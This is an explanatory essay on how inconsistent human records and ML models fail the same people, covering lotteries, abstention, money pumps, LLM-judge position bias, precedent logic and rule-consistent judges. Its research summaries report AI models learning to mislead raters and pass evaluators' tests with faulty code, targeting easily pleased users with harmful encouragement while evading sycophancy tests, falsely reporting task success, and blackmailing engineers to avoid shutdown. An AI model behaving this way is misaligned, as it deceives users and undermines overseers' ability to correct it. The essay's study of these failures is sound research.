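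In experiments on related tasks, such as predicting employment and health insurance from US census data, models generally failed the same people more often when trained on the same records than when trained on separate samples from the same source. There were exceptions, and the effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only group averages could miss it. Sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects. On photographs, models built on a shared pretrained network had less overlap in their failures than models trained from scratch. For companies that buy data, this suggests that building many products on one archive is a greater concern than building them on one general-purpose model, though the experiments were small and some results contradicted this.

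*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. On all eleven datasets, the three systems compared failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of spoken digits, the systems had error rates of 22, 26 and 47 percent. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7 percent of recordings, but they all failed on 12.9 percent. Later improvements seldom helped the people whom all three systems had failed. When one system improved, only about 10 percent of the errors it corrected were on cases that both others got wrong, although such cases made up 27 percent of the errors it could have corrected.

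A high $H$ doesn't prove that shared data or shared models are to blame, because some cases, such as a mumbled digit, are hard for any system. Toups and colleagues chose independence as the baseline to avoid defining which cases are hard. Human judges can also fail on the same cases. On a set of skin images, dermatologists' results overlapped even more than the models' did. So replacing many people with one model need not increase repeated exclusion if those people already made the same mistakes. But in the claims office, Ana and Ben disagree on every mixed claim, so replacing them with a single model removes the chance that a claimant refused by one would be approved by the other.

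### A fixed rule or a lottery

The single model gives two passengers with identical claims the same answer, which the old office could not promise. This can be defended as treating like cases alike, but Creel and Hellman think that principle adds little. Every fixed algorithm satisfies the principle if it requires only that an office apply its rule consistently, even if the rule is a bad one. If the principle instead requires the rule to treat people alike when they are equally suited to the rule's purpose, it repeats the complaint that the tool serves its purpose badly.

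That dismissal seems too quick for an office that pays claims. A fixed rule lets claimants know where they stand, and if the rule is wrong, one successful appeal can expose the error for everyone in the same position. Claimants have no such rule to challenge when an office decides at random. But these advantages exist only if people can find out what the rule is and change it. In the claims office, a few surplus files determined which rule was chosen, and the advantages of having a fixed rule do not justify that choice.

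Choosing a model by its random seed is a lottery held once for a whole class of people. Suppose someone brings one mixed claim to each of ten offices. If a single random draw determined how all ten offices' models decide such claims, the claimant has a 50 percent chance of losing every time. If there was a separate draw for each office's model, the chance is about one in a thousand. The expected number of losses is five in both cases.

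Creel and Hellman therefore recommend keeping several near-equal models and drawing one at random for each decision. In their example, one model finds nine of the ten best applicants and misses Juan, while another misses Alice. Drawing between them gives both a chance and does not make the employer's choices any worse, and a model still picks each successful applicant for a reason. In the claims office, drawing among the four equally accurate rules would remove Cal's errors on clear-cut claims, since every claim that is documented and on time would be approved and every claim that is neither would be refused. Mixed claims would be left to a lottery, with a 50 percent chance of approval.

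The case for a lottery is good when there are more deserving people than places, since some of them must miss out anyway. It is weak for refunds and benefits, where an office can pay every valid claim and a lottery would make it refuse some. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a survey of this research, cites a 2024 study in which users strongly opposed any deliberate randomness in automated decisions.

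### Declining to decide

A model can also abstain on contested cases and leave them to somebody else. Cooper and colleagues train many models on resampled data and take a majority vote, but their method gives no answer if self-consistency, the probability that two of the models agree on a case, falls below a chosen level. At a level of 0.75, a case gets an answer only if at least about 85% of the models vote the same way.

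On the income data, single random forests were wrong 17 percent of the time. The voting method was wrong on 8 percent of the cases it answered, and the models would have been wrong on almost 40 percent of those it declined, so it mostly withheld unreliable answers. However, it left people waiting for a decision, including almost half of those in the COMPAS data. Cooper and colleagues can reduce the number left waiting by averaging groups of models before the final vote, but the error rate on answered cases then rises, to 14 percent on the income data.

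This method detects disagreement between models, which can disappear even when officials still disagree. Suppose an office has a million files on one type of claim and approved 51 percent of them. Chance would shift that share by only about 0.05 percentage points, so every retrained model would approve the claim, and self-consistency would be 1. The method would return an approval with full confidence, although the office is almost evenly divided.

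O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, address this situation. They group people who are identical on every recorded fact and estimate the range of underlying rates that could plausibly have produced each group's results. Then they test whether one answer for the whole group is compatible with that range. If 50 of 100 identical people have the outcome, there is enough data to rule out rates of both 100% and 0%, so the model abstains. A group of three people can rule out little, so the method uses the larger groups they belong to. On COMPAS and two other standard datasets, the method was more accurate on the groups it answered for than the ordinary models O'Neill and Costello compared it with.

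They distinguish groups where the data rule out both answers from groups with too little data, which is useful to a developer because more files of the same kind can help only with the second. When a large group is evenly split, the files already show that the recorded facts don't determine the answer, so the office needs another fact about each case or a decision about which rule to apply.

Somebody still has to handle the cases that the model declines. In the claims office, those are the mixed claims, which make up half of the total. Sending them back to Ana, Ben and Cal would restore the inconsistency where it was worst. Abstention works better if the cases go to one person with the authority to settle the question for all of them, or to someone who can find information missing from the file, as the Harris County magistrates did at their hearings.

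## Exploitable decisions

Philosophers have a standard argument that inconsistent preferences can cost a person money. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) illustrates it with an example set in 1955. An academic who has been offered a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A) would rather have an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C), because it pays much more. The academic prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) to C, because it brings more prestige for only slightly less pay, and prefers A to B for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps the academic has lost $60 and holds contract A again, so the dean can repeat the cycle.

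An office can have cyclic preferences even if nobody in it does. If three managers rank three supply contracts the way the three assessors ranked the drafts, their majority votes form the same cycle as the academic's preferences. A purchasing model that imitates the majority's choices would accept the same three swaps. A reward model that gives each contract a fixed score would not accept all three, because its scores always form a ranking. The risk therefore applies to models that compare options in pairs, or whose preferences change with the prompt.

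### Objections to the money pump

A buyer who knows that all three offers are coming can work backwards. The buyer would accept the last swap, so accepting the second one leads back to A at a loss. Keeping C is better, so the buyer pays for one swap and stops. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* answers this objection with an exploiter who persists after a refusal. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, later defended the argument with weaker assumptions about how the buyer expects to behave after a mistake. In one pump of this kind, the buyer holds A and knows that accepting any of these offers ends the sequence:

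1. Pay a small fee and keep A.
2. After refusing that, swap A for B.
3. After refusing both, swap A for C.

The buyer prefers C to A, so it would take C at the third offer. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the buyer would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and keeping A for a fee. The buyer prefers A even after the fee, so it pays to keep something it already had.

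Another objection is that a buyer could resolve to refuse every offer. Gustafsson replies that such a buyer would choose against its own preferences, and that a buyer who changes its preferences to escape the pump concedes that something was wrong with them. This reply matters less to a company, which can program its purchasing model to refuse any paid swap back to a contract it has already held. But the model needs a record of earlier swaps to apply that rule.

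The third objection is that nobody will ever meet such a dean. Gustafsson answers that whether preferences are rational can't depend on luck, and that the argument isn't meant to show that cyclic preferences are likely to do harm. But an organization cares mainly about the harm, so for practical purposes this objection is the best of the three.

Users could take a model through the whole sequence of swaps if its answers commit the organization to something of value, if they can chain one swap to the next, and if the model handles each request without knowing about the others. A human buyer would probably recognize a supplier who came back for a third swap, but a model without shared memory would not, and users could divide the swaps among several accounts. If the model gives free quotes, users can look for a cycle before spending anything. An organization whose chatbot only answers questions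 cannot lose anything this way.

### Language models as judges

Developers often use language models to judge which of two texts is better, and these judges rarely have true cycles, in which they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles, showing each pair in both orders. They looked at triples of summaries in which a judge had picked the same winner in both orders for every pair. At most 1.7 percent of these formed a cycle, compared with 25 percent for random choices. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found no strict cycles with six judges and two collections of school texts.

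Older models were less consistent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three answers conflicted on 4 to 8 percent of prompts, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21 to 23 percent. A low average can also hide conflicts concentrated in a few documents. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports average rates of 0.8 to 4.1 percent, driven by a small share of documents, typically ones whose summaries differed only subtly.

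The order of the options is much more exploitable. When Zarei and colleagues forced the judges to choose, swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24 to 53 percent of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 55.6 percent of pairs in one dataset. The direction of the bias can also be predictable. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the summary in first position under both orders 52 times as often as it chose the one in second position under both. Anyone who controlled the order could have picked the winner of about half of its comparisons.

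If a judge favors whichever option is listed first, an exploiter could get it to swap A for B and then B for A by always listing the alternative first. This requires only two options of similar quality. Giving the same answer every time doesn't protect the judge, because a steady bias lets the same trick keep working. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, with a test-retest score of 0.992, but was still among the judges most biased by position.

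Brocai and Becker argue that these failures matter less than they seem to, because most reversals occur between texts of similar quality, where a wrong choice does little damage to the overall ranking. One small judge, Gemma-3-4B, gave the same verdict on only 22 percent of pairs after their order was swapped, yet its final ranking correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking. This is reassuring for ranking school texts, whose writers can't influence the presentation order, but less so for bids or applications near a cutoff, which are close in quality and whose writers have a lot to gain. Zarei and colleagues reduced order effects by 44 to 65 percent by letting judges answer "equal" and having them reflect before choosing.

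### Wrong decisions near ordinary cases

A model that memorizes its training files also stores the wrong decisions among them. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, show how these can become openings for someone who can alter a case slightly. They measure adversarial risk, the probability that a random case $x$ lies within a distance $\rho$ of some input $z$ to which the model $f$ gives an answer that is wrong for $x$:

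$$\text{risk}_\rho(f) = P\big(\text{some } z \text{ within } \rho \text{ of } x \text{ has } f(z) \ne f^*(x)\big)$$

where $f^*(x)$ is the correct answer. Their theorem assumes yes-or-no decisions with one correct answer each, training cases drawn at random, labels that are each wrong independently with probability $\eta$, and a model that reproduces every training label. Suppose that $N$ balls of radius $\rho/2$ are enough to cover all possible cases. If the number of training files $m$ satisfies

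$$m \ge \frac{8N}{\eta}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the adversarial risk is at least one quarter. This holds for any kind of model that fits all the labels. With that many files, enough of the well-populated balls contain a wrongly labeled case, and every other case in the same ball is within $\rho$ of it. If ten balls cover the cases and 5 percent of the labels are wrong, about 9,600 files give the guarantee with 95 percent confidence.

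The number of balls usually grows exponentially with the number of facts that describe a case. For pictures of handwritten digits, the theorem would require at least $10^{784}$ examples, but earlier experiments found the effect with 50,000. Paleka and Sanyal prove that a much better guarantee is impossible without further assumptions. They suspect that real neural networks are more vulnerable than the theorem implies because of how they interpolate between training cases.

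They also tested human errors by training networks to fit every label in two photograph collections. The majority of three annotators had mislabeled about 9 percent of the pictures in one collection and 40 percent in the other. Random errors at the same rates left the networks more vulnerable than the human errors did. With 9 percent human errors, the network was almost as robust as one trained on correct labels. People tended to mislabel unusual pictures, which have few ordinary pictures near them.

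By this measure, Cal is a worse influence on a model than an official who errs only on strange cases, because Cal is as likely to decide a clear-cut claim at random as any other. If a model has memorized Cal's approval of an undocumented, late claim, someone with an equally weak claim might succeed by copying the wording of the approved one.

### Choosing which cases enter the records

Even if an organization decides every case correctly, its records can mislead a model when an interested party chooses the cases. *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (Dutz, Shao and colleagues, 2025) studies a high court that applies a fixed rule, a lower court that learns from the high court's rulings, and a litigator who knows how both work and chooses which cases to bring.

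In the simplest version, the lower court copies the most similar past ruling. Suppose an airline's head office approves refund requests up to 30 days late, and its refund model copies the nearest head-office decision. Head office has so far approved one request 9 days late and refused one 61 days late, so the model's cutoff is halfway between them, at 35 days. If a passengers' group appeals a case 29 days late, head office correctly approves it and the cutoff moves to 45 days. If the finance department instead sends up a case 31 days late, head office correctly refuses it and the cutoff moves to 20 days.

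A litigator can even gain by losing a case. In one of the paper's examples, the high court would refuse only a small group of claims, while the litigator wants those approved and all others refused. The lower court approves every claim when it has no rulings to copy. The litigator brings a claim from the small group, and the high court refuses it. The lower court now has only a refusal to copy, so it refuses every claim, which is nearly what the litigator wanted.

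Dutz and colleagues also consider a lower court that separates approvals from refusals with the widest possible margin. The litigator can produce any achievable dividing line with two well-placed cases. To be achievable, a line must not differ too much from the high court's own and must be consistent with every past ruling. If some old rulings conflict with the high court's present rule, the litigator needs at most $2d+1$ cases, where $d$ is the number of facts per case, provided that the high court discards old rulings it can't reconcile with new ones.

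Real litigators know much less about how a court will rule, and most developers train on thousands of files. But a few cases can still matter when the files are nearly balanced. If an office has approved 492 of 1,000 documented but late claims, 17 more approvals would change the model's most likely answer for all such claims from denial to approval. A claims agency could get those approvals by filing when Ana is on duty. Outsiders may therefore be able to choose who decides their cases in an inconsistent office, as well as which cases to file. Someone who controls which pairs of outputs people compare has similar power over a reward model.

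### Pleasing the least careful raters

When developers train a model on people's approval, the model may find the weaknesses in their judgment on its own. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They rewarded answers using models of human preference, and programs using two simple tests like those that evaluators tend to write. Forty-five people then judged the results, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

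Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. In one of the question-answering experiments, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when only some raters are easy to please. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users described temptations such as drug use, and some rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2 percent of users did so, the model learned to recognize and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard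 tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

Filtering bad conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. In a booking task, however, it led the model to talk users out of booking instead of falsely reporting success. No real users took part, but the experiment shows why identifiable raters are a particular risk. A model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate it, so it can learn only what pleases annotators on average. If an office's records show who reviewed each piece of work, a model could learn to write differently for each reviewer.

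*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a slight bias among raters becomes a strong habit in the model. It proves that light training to increase a reward makes a model agree with users' mistakes more often if replies that agree earn more reward on average than replies that correct the mistake. The raters' choices create that gap in reward.

Suppose 10 percent of raters always prefer the reply that agrees with the user, and the other 90 percent don't know the facts and choose at random. The agreeing reply then wins 55 percent of comparisons, so its reward is higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. If the penalty for departing from the original model is set at $\tau = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4. A model that agreed half the time before training will agree 88 percent of the time afterward. The random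 choices cancel out, so the biased minority determines what the model learns.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user had either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, the reward models scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest.

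### Human offices are exploitable too

People also take advantage of inconsistent officials. Lawyers file cases in courts they expect to be favorable, which is known as forum shopping, and refused applicants apply again. In the claims office, a documented but late claim has a 50 percent chance of approval each time, because each filing goes to a random official. If nobody notices the repeats, a claimant willing to file five times has a 97 percent chance of at least one approval.

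A model that samples its answers gives repeat claimants the same odds as the old office, but they can query it five times in seconds, while five filings with the office might take half a year. If the model always gives its most likely answer, resubmitting an identical claim gains nothing. The claimant can still change the wording until the answer changes, and other claimants can then copy the wording that worked. Tricks spread less easily in a human office, because advice to get a particular official doesn't help someone whose claim goes to a different one.

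The organization can use the same speed and uniformity to defend itself. It can log every query and rerun old claims through the model with one irrelevant detail changed to see which answers change. It could not test Ben this way, because he would notice if he were given the same claim a hundred times. Once the organization has tested a correction, it can apply it to all future claims at once, whereas a memo to staff may take months to change what they do.

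None of the studies cited here measures whether a human office or a model loses more to exploitation. The answer probably depends on how closely the organization watches its model. If nobody reads the logs, one successful wording could work thousands of times before anyone notices, whereas a human office's slower pace would have limited the losses. Logs don't help against outsiders who have a copy of the model, since they can search for weaknesses on their own computers and submit only the claim that works.

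## Giving the model a rule the records lack

The claims office's files equally support paying and denying a claim that is documented but late, so better statistics can't determine which the office should do. To supply a rule, a developer can instead borrow the methods lawyers use to reason from precedents, train the model on the reasons behind decisions, or have the organization write its rule down.

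### What a precedent requires

Lawyers often argue a fortiori, that is, if a weaker case won, a stronger one should win too. In 2011 the philosopher John Horty proposed two formal models of this reasoning. The simpler one, the result model, needs only the facts and outcome of each past case, and a judgment about which side each fact favors. If an office has paid a claim that was 20 days late with a blurred receipt, it must also pay one that is 10 days late with a clear receipt. An archive is consistent if no decision in it breaks this requirement.

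The precedent approach requires people to say whether each fact counts for or against an outcome, which Dawes thought people do well, but not how much it matters. Ordinary case-based software lacks this information, so it suggests the outcome of the most similar past cases regardless of which side the differences favor. *An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law* (Nouwens, Borg and Prakken, 2024) applies the precedent approach to decisions about fitness to drive at the Dutch licensing office.

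Horty's other model, the reason model, also uses the reason that the court gave. Suppose a court decides a case with facts $X$ and gives the reason $U$, a set of facts that favor the winner. The decision then ranks some sets of facts above others:

$$V < W \quad \text{if} \quad V \subseteq X \ \text{ and } \ U \subseteq W$$

Here $V$ is any set of facts favoring the loser, and $W$ is any set favoring the winner. The court's reason outweighed all the facts favoring the loser in that case, so a reason that includes it and adds more must outweigh those facts too. Later courts may not contradict this ranking.

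If the archive already contains a contradiction, no new decision can make it consistent, so the model would forbid every decision.

### Deciding despite a conflict

Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, works out a repair that Horty had suggested. Courts don't have to keep the archive $\Gamma$ consistent, but a new decision $c$ must not add conflicts to those already there:

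$$\text{conflicts}(\Gamma \cup \{c\}) \subseteq \text{conflicts}(\Gamma)$$

Canavotto's example concerns people who moved abroad and want to stop paying income tax at home.

| Person | Facts favoring the home country | Facts favoring the person | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. A | Only one month abroad | Permanent job abroad | Home country wins because of the short stay |
| Mrs. B | Only one month abroad | Permanent job and bank account abroad | Mrs. B wins because of the job |
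| Mr. C | Only one month abroad, house at home | Permanent job abroad | Open |

The first two decisions conflict, since one ranks a short stay above a job and the other does the reverse. They still settle Mr. C's case. He can't rely on Mrs. B's victory, because she did not own a house at home. A decision in his favor would rank a job above a short stay and a house combined. No court has done that, and doing so would contradict the decision against Mr. A, so the home country must win.

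Canavotto proves that a decision is forbidden exactly when at least one past case defeats it and none supports it. A past case defeats a decision if it went the other way for a reason that is also present in the new case, even though the reason now proposed was present in the past case too. A past case supports a decision if it went the same way, for a reason no stronger than the one now proposed, against at least as much opposition as there is in the new case. At least one decision is always allowed, so a court never receives contradictory orders.

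The check also takes little computation. With 20 facts favoring each side, comparing every possible pair of reasons would take about a trillion steps ($2^{40}$). Canavotto's shortcut takes at most 3,000 steps with 1,000 past cases for each side.

In the claims office, Ana has approved late claims because they were documented, and Ben has refused identical claims because they were late. When a similar claim arrives, approval and refusal each have a past case that supports them and one that defeats them. The method correctly allows both, since the precedents don't settle the question, but the office still has to decide the claim.

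For such situations, Canavotto suggests preferring a decision with fewer defeating cases and at least as many supporting ones. Ana's rule could then win simply because she had handled more claims than Ben. It might be better to consider the seniority of whoever decided, or whether the decision predates a change of policy. But *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) points out that standard models of precedent treat a past case as binding if its facts are relevant, regardless of who decided it or when.

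### How often real cases conflict

Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues used the result model to measure consistency in several datasets (*A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, 2024). In the COMPAS data, 5,400 of 5,873 cases conflicted with at least one other case, leaving 8 percent consistent.

Two people accounted for about three-quarters of the conflicts. One was a 23-year-old man who did not reoffend despite 11 earlier offenses, and the other was a 49-year-old woman who reoffended despite having none. By a fortiori reasoning, his case implies that about 69 percent of the people in the data should not have reoffended, while hers implies that about 85 percent should have.

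Precedent doesn't guide whether people reoffend, so there was little reason to expect consistency here. When van Woerkom and colleagues relabeled a simplified version of the data with a short rule based on age and earlier offenses, every case was consistent. So the measure can detect a rule, but a low score doesn't show how many decisions were wrong. In the claims office, if Cal refuses one documented, punctual claim, that implies the office should refuse every claim, and if Cal approves one undocumented, late claim, that implies it should approve every claim. Those two files alone would reduce the archive's consistency to zero.

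A low consistency score can also come from wrongly assuming that each fact always favors the same outcome. One dataset contained 99,988 invented applications for a benefit that helps pensioners visit a spouse in the hospital, all decided by a single rule without error. Only 49 or 71 percent counted as consistent, depending on the statistical method used to decide whether each fact helped or hurt the applicant. The assumption failed for distance, because under the rule living near the hospital helped applicants whose spouse was an inpatient and hurt those whose spouse was an outpatient.

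Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray (2025), in *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, studied 201 US court rulings on whether police had grounds to keep holding a driver on suspicion of carrying drugs. Every recorded fact favored the police. Some courts found enough suspicion from the contents of the vehicle alone, while others found too little even when that fact and several more were present.

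Morello and colleagues compared ways of predicting a ruling from conflicting precedents. The scores are macro-F1, as in the study of French custody rulings.

| Method | Rulings answered | Score on those answered | Score on all, with gaps filled by the more common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only if all applicable precedents agree | 69% | 84 | 73 |
| Follow the majority of applicable precedents | 83% | 79 | 75 |
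| Weight precedents by reliability | 86% | 78 | 75 |
| Random forest, without precedents | 100% | 74 | 74 |

The strict method abstains both when precedents conflict and when no precedent applies, so its 31 percent abstention rate isn't the rate of conflict. Across all rulings, the methods differ very little. The precedent methods' main advantage is that they can identify the past cases behind each answer.

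The weighted method estimates a precedent's reliability $\theta$ as the share of other cases within its reach that came out the same way. If both outcomes are equally common overall, each precedent for the police multiplies the odds in their favor by $\theta/(1-\theta)$, and each precedent for the driver divides them by the same expression. If two precedents with a reliability of 55 percent favor the police and one with a reliability of 80 percent favors the driver, the method gives the police a probability of 27 percent, even though more precedents favor them. This method is also a form of imitation, because it measures reliability by agreement with other rulings. If most courts misread the law in the same way, their precedents would get the most weight.

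### Training on reasons

A model can learn more from a file that explains a decision than from the decision alone. Tao and Shokri tested a simple version of this using drawings of triangular-headed foxes and round-headed cats. The "explanation" was a highlighted patch showing a corner of the triangle or part of the curve. Training alternated between two steps. The first adjusted the network to match the labels. The second adjusted one layer to bring the network's internal features for the whole drawing closer to those for the patch alone.

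Two networks trained on 50 drawings without highlights agreed on only 56 percent of test drawings on average, little better than chance. With highlights, they agreed on 93 percent, and their accuracy at telling bare triangles from circles rose from 59 to 77 percent.

The labels in this experiment never conflicted, and the researchers who chose the highlights knew the rule. The equivalent in the claims office would be to highlight the documents in Ana's files and the dates in Ben's, which would help a model separate the two rules but not choose between them.

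Language models can learn from reasons stated in words. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used a test made of fictional dilemmas in which earlier AI models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Training Claude on cases like those in the test improved its score on the test but not on separate audits of its behavior. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehavior on the test to about zero, even though the people faced the dilemmas in that data and Claude did not. The advice data contained three million tokens, and a dataset closer to the test had needed 28 times as many for the same improvement. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced misbehavior by more than a factor of three.

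Kutasov and colleagues suspect the advice worked because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. That is plausible, but the advice also differed from the test-like cases in subject and setting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. The experiments also used older Claude models.

Anthropic also began with principles it had written itself. An organization that trains a model on its archive has only the reasons its officials recorded, which they may have written after making up their minds. An official who must justify a refusal will usually find a reason, even if it played no part in the decision. A model trained on these files learns how the office defends its decisions, which may differ from how it makes them.

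The reason model provides a partial check on the reasons officials give. If an official refuses one claim "because it was late" but approves others that were just as late and no stronger in any other way, lateness can't be the whole reason. The check won't expose an official who gives the same false reason every time.

### Writing the rule down

The most direct remedy is for the organization to state its rule, as AI developers already do for their models. Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* (2026) the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and aims to make all its other guidance and training consistent with the document, but acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it.

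People can interpret the same written rule differently. For example, "Pay documented claims" leaves unclear whether a photo of a receipt counts as a document. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Luxi He and others, which found that the meaning given to a specification can vary with the model and the strategy used to interpret it.

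Liao and colleagues studied what happens when rules appear together. They used judge models, which are language models that check whether an output breaks a rule. Six of these assessed 500 exchanges between users and AI systems against 57 rules, a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Each judge model saw the whole list at once and then, in separate requests, each rule alone. Breaking any rule counts as breaking the list. With "yes, violated" scored as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0, a consistent judge model should satisfy

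$$Y(\text{whole list}) = \max_i \, Y(\text{rule } i)$$

With two rules, the judge models' verdicts on the whole list conflicted with their verdicts on single rules in roughly 10 to 30 percent of exchanges. With all 57 rules, they conflicted in 40 to 80 percent, nearly always because the models were more lenient when they saw the whole list. In one exchange, an AI told a user that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw all 57.

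The judge models read individual rules more leniently when other rules surrounded them. When they had to give a verdict on each rule before the overall one, the overall verdict almost always followed from the others, so they weren't combining the verdicts wrongly. Requiring the itemized verdicts reduced inconsistency for three models and increased it for two.

This kind of leniency can be legitimate. Lawyers read each provision of a statute in light of the rest, and a rule about warmth may properly give way to one about honesty. Liao and colleagues object that a judge model makes these adjustments silently and may weaken rules the developer meant to be absolute.

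### Training a judge model to be consistent

Liao and colleagues then trained one judge model, Gemma-4-31B, by reinforcement learning. They rewarded it according to the probability that its verdict on the whole list matched the combination of the original model's verdicts on individual rules. On new exchanges, its inconsistency rate fell from 71 to 37.5 percent. Training changed 36 percent of its verdicts on the whole list but only 4 percent of those on individual rules. The average length of its reasoning about the list also rose from 1,600 tokens to about 2,200.

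Matching the separate verdicts doesn't make the model more accurate. If a judge model wrongly reported a violation 2 percent of the time for each of 57 rules, independently, it would find at least one violation in 68 percent of faultless exchanges ($1 - 0.98^{57}$). Some of the leniency with the full list may therefore correct for overly strict readings of single rules, and the training would remove that correction. If most of the combined verdicts are "yes", the reward also favors a model that says "yes" too readily. Liao and colleagues checked for this, and the trained Gemma model still used all three answers.

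They consider it equally valid to train in the other direction, so that the verdicts on single rules match the verdict on the whole list. The court that found a contract and a breach but no liability had a similar choice between judging the parts and judging the whole. Here the developer makes that choice, and the training makes the model's verdicts consistent with it.

Rewriting the rules also helped, without any change to the judge model. In an automated procedure, one model revised the rules while another searched for exchanges that a panel of judge models would interpret differently. Under the two best revisions, judgments went from inconsistent to consistent on 18 and 21 percent of new exchanges, and from consistent to inconsistent on 4 percent. Both revisions stated which rules take priority and added exemptions.

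An organization could use its archive in the same way, by giving several officials a draft policy and a sample of old claims with the decisions removed, then revising the draft wherever their answers differ. The claims office would soon discover that its policy has to cover documented claims that arrive late.

According to Liao and colleagues, AI developers' early sets of rules were fairly simple, flat lists, while recent ones from OpenAI and Anthropic rank some rules above others. Ranking the rules doesn't remove the inconsistency, which persisted when the researchers restored OpenAI's original ranking. Many of the largest shifts involved rules of style such as "Be warm" and "Be creative", but all six judge models were also more lenient about a rule against pursuing goals that the AI had not been given. A refund policy should be easier to write than rules for an assistant that answers questions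 on any subject, because a refund desk gets the same few kinds of request every day and can have a rule for each.

### A consistent rule can still be a bad one

An office that refuses every claim is consistent, and so was the admissions program at St George's when it marked down women. A check based on precedents might not have caught the program's bias, because such a check takes as given whether each fact counts for or against an applicant. If a developer learns this from biased files, the check will count being a woman against an applicant, and refusing her will agree with precedent.

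Van Woerkom and colleagues learned from data whether each factor counts for or against an outcome, and in their COMPAS analysis being male counts toward reoffending. That may be sound as a prediction, but somebody has to decide whether it is an acceptable reason to treat a person differently. Somebody also has to choose whose explanations a model should learn from, and which clause of a written policy takes priority when two conflict. If the organization makes these choices openly, other people can examine and dispute them, as they can the makeup of a jury in jury learning.

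Evidence about outcomes can help in choosing a rule. Suppose the claims office audits its mixed claims, half of which are documented but late and half undocumented but on time. It finds that 90 percent of the documented claims and 40 percent of the undocumented ones are genuine. Ana's rule then gets 25 percent of mixed claims wrong and Ben's gets 75 percent wrong, although both rules are consistent.

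Under Ana's rule, the office refuses the undocumented claims, 40 percent of which are genuine. If it instead paid any claim with either merit, it would pay those claims but also the other 60 percent, which are false. That rule is better only if refusing a genuine claim is more than one and a half times as bad as paying a false one. The office has to judge this itself because the audit doesn't settle it.
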